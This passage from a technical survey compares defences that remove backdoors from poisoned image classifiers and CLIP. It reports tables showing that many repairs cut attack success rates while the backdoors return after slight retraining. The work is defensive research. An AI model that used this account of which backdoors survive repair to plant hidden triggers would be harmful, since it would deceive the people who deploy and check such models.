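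The last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten neurons, each producing the score for one class, so finding a suspicious neuron there amounts to guessing the attacker's target class. The search is easy, but it doesn't locate the neurons in earlier layers that detect the trigger.

*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities Based on Unlearning Weight Changes and Backdoor Activeness* (2024) also raises the loss on clean data and ranks neurons by how much their weights change. It sets some of the weights in the highest-ranked neurons to zero, then fine-tunes the network while limiting unusually active neurons.

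These two methods seem to contradict the reasoning behind Fisher scores. In the first step of loss ascent, each weight moves in proportion to its average gradient on clean data. A large average gradient usually means a high empirical Fisher score, so the methods tend to flag weights that an EWC penalty would protect. A neuron that responds only to the trigger gets no gradient from clean images, so it wouldn't stand out at first.

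One possible explanation is that loss ascent has to move the predictions to some wrong class, and the backdoor has already made the target class easy to reach. The weights leading to that class would then change most. Large changes would therefore point to the target class more than to the trigger detectors, and they would appear only after many steps of ascent. The Fisher score describes the network before the first step.

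### Subtracting a backdoor direction

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, remove a direction from the weights, as OrthoPurify does, but find it with triggered images. Their method, TBAR, fine-tunes the backdoored network θ_b on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor. If the new weights are θ_t, the repaired weights are

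θ_b − α(θ_t − θ_b).

The strength α comes from a search on a small validation set. If fine-tuning took only one small step, subtracting the resulting weight change would be the same as raising the loss on triggered images. Over many steps, the two methods differ. Fine-tuning slows down as the network learns the triggered images, so the weight change stays finite, whereas loss ascent speeds up as the backdoor weakens.

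TBAR assumes that the defender either has examples with the real trigger or can reconstruct a good substitute from the network and some clean data. It also assumes that the clean task and the backdoor occupy separate directions in the weights, so that subtracting the backdoor leaves the clean task intact.

With the real trigger, Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. They fine-tuned its image encoder on datasets with 3 per cent poison, then used 2,000 triggered images for the repair. Here are the results for BadNets, averaged over four runs:

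| Dataset | ACC before fine-tuning (%) | ACC with backdoor (%) | ACC after TBAR (%) | ASR with backdoor (%) | ASR after TBAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 61.46 | 74.43 | 70.68 | 91.40 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.46 | 88.77 | 85.61 | 99.96 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet | 59.58 | 67.23 | 63.85 | 93.56 | 1.96 |

Across three datasets and three attacks, TBAR kept an average of about 96 per cent of the backdoored network's accuracy. This average understates the damage, because CLIP could already classify many of the images before fine-tuning. On ImageNet, fine-tuning added 7.65 points of accuracy, and TBAR removed 3.38 of them, or 44 per cent.

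Abdelraheem and colleagues learned a direction from a backdoored ImageNet model and used it to remove backdoors from CIFAR-100 and SUN397 models with the same trigger, even though the SUN397 attack used a different target label. They report that the method also works with reconstructed triggers, preserving over 90 per cent of clean accuracy.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The repairs differ in what the defender must have and in what they change:

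| Repair | Needs besides the network | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | clean set | removes neurons | neurons used for both clean inputs and the trigger |
| I-BAU | clean set | all weights | unstable training, failure on SIG and Narcissus |
| FT-SAM | clean set | all weights | loss of accuracy |
| SEAM | clean set | all weights | needs enough data to relearn the task |
| ULRL | clean set | mainly suspicious last-layer neurons | doesn't locate trigger detectors in earlier layers |
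| Clean-unlearning weight changes | clean set | parts of selected neurons, then fine-tuning | may select weights that the task needs |
| TBAR | triggered examples or a reconstructed trigger | one direction in the weights | an inaccurate trigger gives the wrong direction |
| FIP | clean set | all weights, or only singular values | no direct pressure on trigger-only neurons |
| Fine-purifying | clean set and pre-trained weights | weights that drifted too far | backdoors already in the pre-trained weights |
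| SSD | poisoned examples and reference data | weights with high Fisher ratios | spread-out backdoors, sensitivity to the threshold |

Ranking the methods is harder because most comparisons come from researchers promoting one of them. This is true of the main results for Fine-purifying, NGF and FIP, but SSD has had outside tests by Goel and colleagues and by Aramandla.

Results for the same repair can also differ greatly between studies. Zhu and colleagues found that I-BAU left an ASR of 46.40 per cent on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a Blended backdoor and a 10 per cent poison rate. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (called *Superficial Safety* below) reports 5.20 per cent for the same combination. Both studies took their attacks from the BackdoorBench software, but sharing a benchmark doesn't remove differences in training and tuning.

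### Testing repaired networks by retraining them

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain most of the backdoor. If a repair breaks only one link between the trigger detectors and the attacker's label, a little training could restore the backdoor. A network that never had a backdoor would have to learn the whole backdoor from scratch.

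*Superficial Safety* uses this difference to test for hidden backdoors. The test trains a repaired network for five epochs on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which one to ten are poisoned, depending on the attack. The number of poisoned images has to be small because more would teach the backdoor to a clean network as well.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks with a poison rate of 5 per cent, averaged over four attacks (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC). LC leaves the labels of poisoned images correct. "Exact repair" is an ideal case where the defender knows the trigger and trains the network on triggered images with their true labels.

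| Network | ASR before retraining (%) | ASR after retraining (%) | Range after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.72 | 2.73 | 0.20–8.12 |
| Exact repair | 1.34 | 2.22 | 0.41–4.93 |
| ANP | 1.48 | 83.90 | 54.93–100 |
| I-BAU | 2.88 | 98.32 | 93.99–100 |
| FT-SAM | 3.02 | 87.26 | 72.20–100 |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.66 | 93.94 | 85.53–100 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.55 | 92.09 | 68.57–100 |

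All five practical repairs looked successful before retraining. Feature shift tuning had a lower ASR than the network without a backdoor, but its backdoor returned almost completely after retraining. The defender therefore can't tell from a low ASR how thoroughly a repair has removed the backdoor. ANP did badly even though the experimenters had given it an advantage by choosing its threshold partly by ASR.

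BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. Exact repair trains the network to ignore the real trigger, and only exact repair lasted. The reconstructed triggers must have missed something, which is also a concern for TBAR and other methods that rely on reconstruction.

Retraining restored some backdoors less than others. On a ResNet-50, it raised the attack success rate of BadNets to only 17.94 per cent after repair with I-BAU, and that of LC to only 17.96 per cent after repair with FT-SAM. On the ResNet-18 with a 10 per cent poison rate, the attack success rate of Blended returned to 32.16 per cent after repair with FT-SAM.

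Fast recovery is good evidence of a remaining backdoor, but tuning a network on a small clean set may also help it learn any new trigger faster. Comparison with the network in the first row can't rule this out, because that network was never repaired. Exact repair isn't an ideal control either, because it teaches the network to give the correct answer when the trigger is present, which could protect it against relearning. A better control would apply ANP or FT-SAM to a clean network and then retrain it in the same way.

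The test also gives the tester more power than most attackers have. Someone who could retrain the network freely could plant a new backdoor anyway. The danger is more realistic when a user fine-tunes a repaired network on data that still contain a few poisoned examples.

### Distance from the backdoored weights

*Superficial Safety* also measures ASR as the repaired weights are mixed linearly with increasing proportions of the backdoored ones. With exact repair, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored weights made up more than 80 per cent of the mixture. With the other repairs, ASR tended to rise above 20 per cent once they made up more than half. Exact repair had moved the network further from the region where the backdoor works, which fits Wei and colleagues' argument that distance weakens a backdoor.

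The study's repair, path-aware minimisation (PAM), is based on this result. PAM reconstructs the trigger with BTI-DBF and then trains on triggered images with correct labels. It computes each gradient at a point between the current weights and the backdoored weights. The backdoor is stronger there, so the gradient stays large after ASR has fallen at the current weights.

In the study's own tests on the ResNet-18 with 5 per cent poison, PAM kept ASR at an average of 4.55 per cent after retraining, with an ACC of 92.35 per cent, but the step size differed between attacks. Zhu and colleagues later found an average ASR of 45.18 per cent for PAM over ten attacks. Some of these attacks were harder, but the two studies' results also differ on easy ones. At a poison rate of 10 per cent, ASR for BadNets after PAM and retraining was 1.47 per cent in the first study and 58.10 per cent in the second.

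### The 2026 retraining results

Zhu and colleagues ran the retraining test on three datasets. They report that ASR rose above 80 per cent in most cases for three leading repairs: BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU, which trains the network on altered images that fool it both before and after the repair.

The detailed results support this for Tiny-ImageNet, where ASR exceeded 80 per cent in 24 of 30 combinations of repair and attack, compared with only 12 of 30 on CIFAR-10 and 7 of 27 on GTSRB. Four of the nine GTSRB backdoors had an ASR below 80 per cent even before the repair, so that threshold is a poor standard for them. In some of the other cases, the repair had never removed the backdoor, so it could not return.

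These are the CIFAR-10 averages over ten attacks. BI-BAU is the version of Zhu and colleagues' method that can be used without knowing the target class.

| Repair | ACC (%) | ASR after repair (%) | ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | – |
| Exact repair | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 |
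| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 |

Refool, an attack whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass, is an important exception to the average result for exact repair. Its ASR returned to 70.80 per cent even though the defender had used the real trigger. Either exact repair is incomplete when the trigger resembles a natural feature, or a network without the backdoor can learn this trigger during the test. A clean network's result for Refool would distinguish these explanations, but the detailed results don't include one.

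The studies also report different results for ANP. After networks repaired with ANP were retrained, the BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 100 per cent in *Superficial Safety* but 3.60 per cent in the 2026 tests, although both used the same type of network, poison rate and number of poisoned images. The result of the retraining test seems to depend on details of the repair or the retraining that neither study tested separately.

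Another kind of test leaves the weights unchanged and uses altered inputs to try to revive the backdoor. Across the same ten attacks, the average ASR was 45.74 per cent for SAU and 5.75 per cent for BI-BAU. A further kind of test compares the repaired network's internal activity on triggered images with that of the clean and backdoored networks. On Zhu and colleagues' scale, a clean network scores 0.12 and the backdoored one 0.88.

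The activity scores don't agree with the retraining results. For BadNets, the network repaired with SAU scored 0.17, close to a clean network's score, but its ASR rose to 96.90 per cent after retraining. The network repaired with ANP scored 0.62, but its ASR rose to only 3.60 per cent. A defender who relied on either test alone could draw the wrong conclusion.

### A continual-learning account of complete removal

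Zhu and colleagues treat the clean task, the backdoor and the repair as tasks that the network learns in that order. Continual learning methods are usually designed to keep a new task from erasing an old one. Here the repair should erase the backdoor but preserve the clean task.

Suppose that planting the backdoor changed the clean weights by b, and the repair changes them by u. If the changes are small enough to treat the network as linear, then its output on an input x differs from the clean network's by

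∇f(x) · (b + u).

Removal is complete when this difference is zero for both clean and triggered inputs, as it is when u = −b. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a repair must move directly against the backdoor and at right angles to the clean task.

Moving exactly against b is sufficient, but the argument doesn't show that it is necessary. The repair can also include any change that affects neither clean nor triggered outputs. The argument also relies on a linear approximation that holds best for very wide networks and short moves, but a lasting repair may have to move far.

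Training a network on the BadNets backdoor and the clean task in either order gave similar accuracy and attack success rate, which supports the idea that the two are separate tasks. BadNets is an easy case, though, since its patch has little in common with ordinary features.

The defender doesn't know b, so they have to estimate it from inputs that act like triggers. This is where shared features cause trouble. Suppose that one clean output and one triggered output each have a gradient of length 1 with respect to the weights, and that the repair must lower the triggered output by 1. Following the triggered gradient does this, but it also changes the clean output if the two gradients overlap. The defender can avoid this side effect by moving at right angles to the clean gradient, but must then move further:

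| Angle between the gradients | Change in clean output along the triggered gradient | Length of the move that leaves clean output unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | −0.50 | 1.15 |
| 30° | −0.87 | 2 |
| 10° | −0.98 | 5.76 |

Removing the backdoor does not damage clean behaviour at 90 degrees. At 10 degrees, the defender must either damage clean behaviour or make a long move for which the linear approximation may no longer hold. An incomplete repair is a likely compromise, because a short move can lower the attack success rate (ASR) without cancelling the whole backdoor.

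### BI-BAU

BI-BAU alternates between two steps. The first alters clean images so that the suspect network treats them like triggered ones while the network under repair can still recognise their original content. The second trains the network to give these images their correct labels. It also adds two Fisher terms. If δ is the distance moved from the suspect weights, they are

δᵀF_cδ and 1/(1 + δᵀF_uδ),

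where F_c comes from clean images and F_u from the altered ones. The first term is an EWC penalty that protects clean behaviour. The second rewards movement in directions that matter to the altered images. It starts at 1, falls to 0.5 when δᵀF_uδ reaches 1, and to 0.1 when it reaches 9. The reward therefore fades as the weights move away, which avoids the runaway movement of loss ascent.

Like SSD, BI-BAU compares Fisher information from clean and trigger-like inputs, but it creates the trigger-like inputs from the clean set.

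On CIFAR-10, BI-BAU's average ASR after retraining was 12.48 per cent, close to the 10.04 per cent for exact repair. Its training took 418 seconds on a ResNet-18, compared with 308 seconds for standard training. It was less effective against attacks that share features with the clean task. On Tiny-ImageNet, ASR after retraining was 96.72 per cent for SIG and 66.68 per cent for Narcissus.

Zhu and colleagues also tested BI-BAU on attacks designed to make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network. It kept the attack success rate below 10 per cent after retraining, but accuracy fell by almost 18 points. They acknowledge that attacks that entangle the two kinds of image more strongly might defeat the method altogether. They have tested it only on image classifiers and CLIP, not on language models.

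BI-BAU also used one set of settings for ordinary attacks and another for attacks known to share features with the clean task, such as Refool and SIG. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't make that choice, so the reported results are probably better than that defender would get.

### What the results imply for Fisher repairs

BI-BAU, a repair with Fisher terms, can do well in a retraining test, although the evidence comes from BI-BAU's designers. Their comparison of its components is more informative about Fisher penalties. Below, "protection" means the EWC penalty plus a term that preserves the content of the altered images, and "opposition" means the reversed Fisher term plus a term that aligns the altered images with the estimated backdoor direction. The results are averages over four CIFAR-10 attacks.

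| Version | ACC (%) | ASR after repair (%) | ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 85.12 | 5.32 | 65.67 |
| With protection | 87.08 | 10.15 | 74.62 |
| With opposition | 80.82 | 3.00 | 6.82 |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.16 | 1.60 | 5.50 |

Protection alone raised accuracy by two points but made the backdoor easier to restore. Opposition made the repair more durable, and protection then recovered most of the lost accuracy without restoring the backdoor. The experiment groups each Fisher term with another term, so it doesn't measure the effect of the Fisher information by itself.

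The pattern still matters for methods such as FIP, whose EWC penalty provides protection. FIP's trace penalty doesn't use an estimate of the backdoor's direction. It may still move the network far enough, but a low ASR doesn't show that it has.

The penalty is harder to choose when a backdoor shares features with clean inputs. For attacks with strong entanglement, Zhu and colleagues list an EWC penalty weight of 0.01 instead of 1. This fits the earlier concern that protecting weights important to clean inputs also protects part of a backdoor that uses the same weights.

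A diagonal Fisher adds another difficulty, because it can't represent the right angle that the continual-learning account requires. The full matrix can, and the defender can calculate its penalty without storing it:

δᵀF_cδ = average of (gₙ · δ)²,

where gₙ is the gradient for clean example n. A move at right angles to every clean gradient costs nothing, however many high-scoring weights it changes. For 500 images and a network with 11.2 million weights, the stored gradients would take about 22 GB, or the defender could recompute them in batches. The BI-BAU formulas contain the full matrix, but a comparison with a diagonal version would be needed to measure how much the interactions help.

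Neither retraining study tested NGF, FIP, Fine-purifying or SSD, so it is unknown whether these repairs survive retraining. NGF would be especially useful to test because it changes only the last layer and leaves the trigger detectors in place. SSD shrinks the suspected trigger weights directly, but this may not stop the backdoor from returning, since backdoors often returned after ANP, which also removes suspected neurons. A fair test would retrain each repaired network alongside a clean network that had gone through the same repair.
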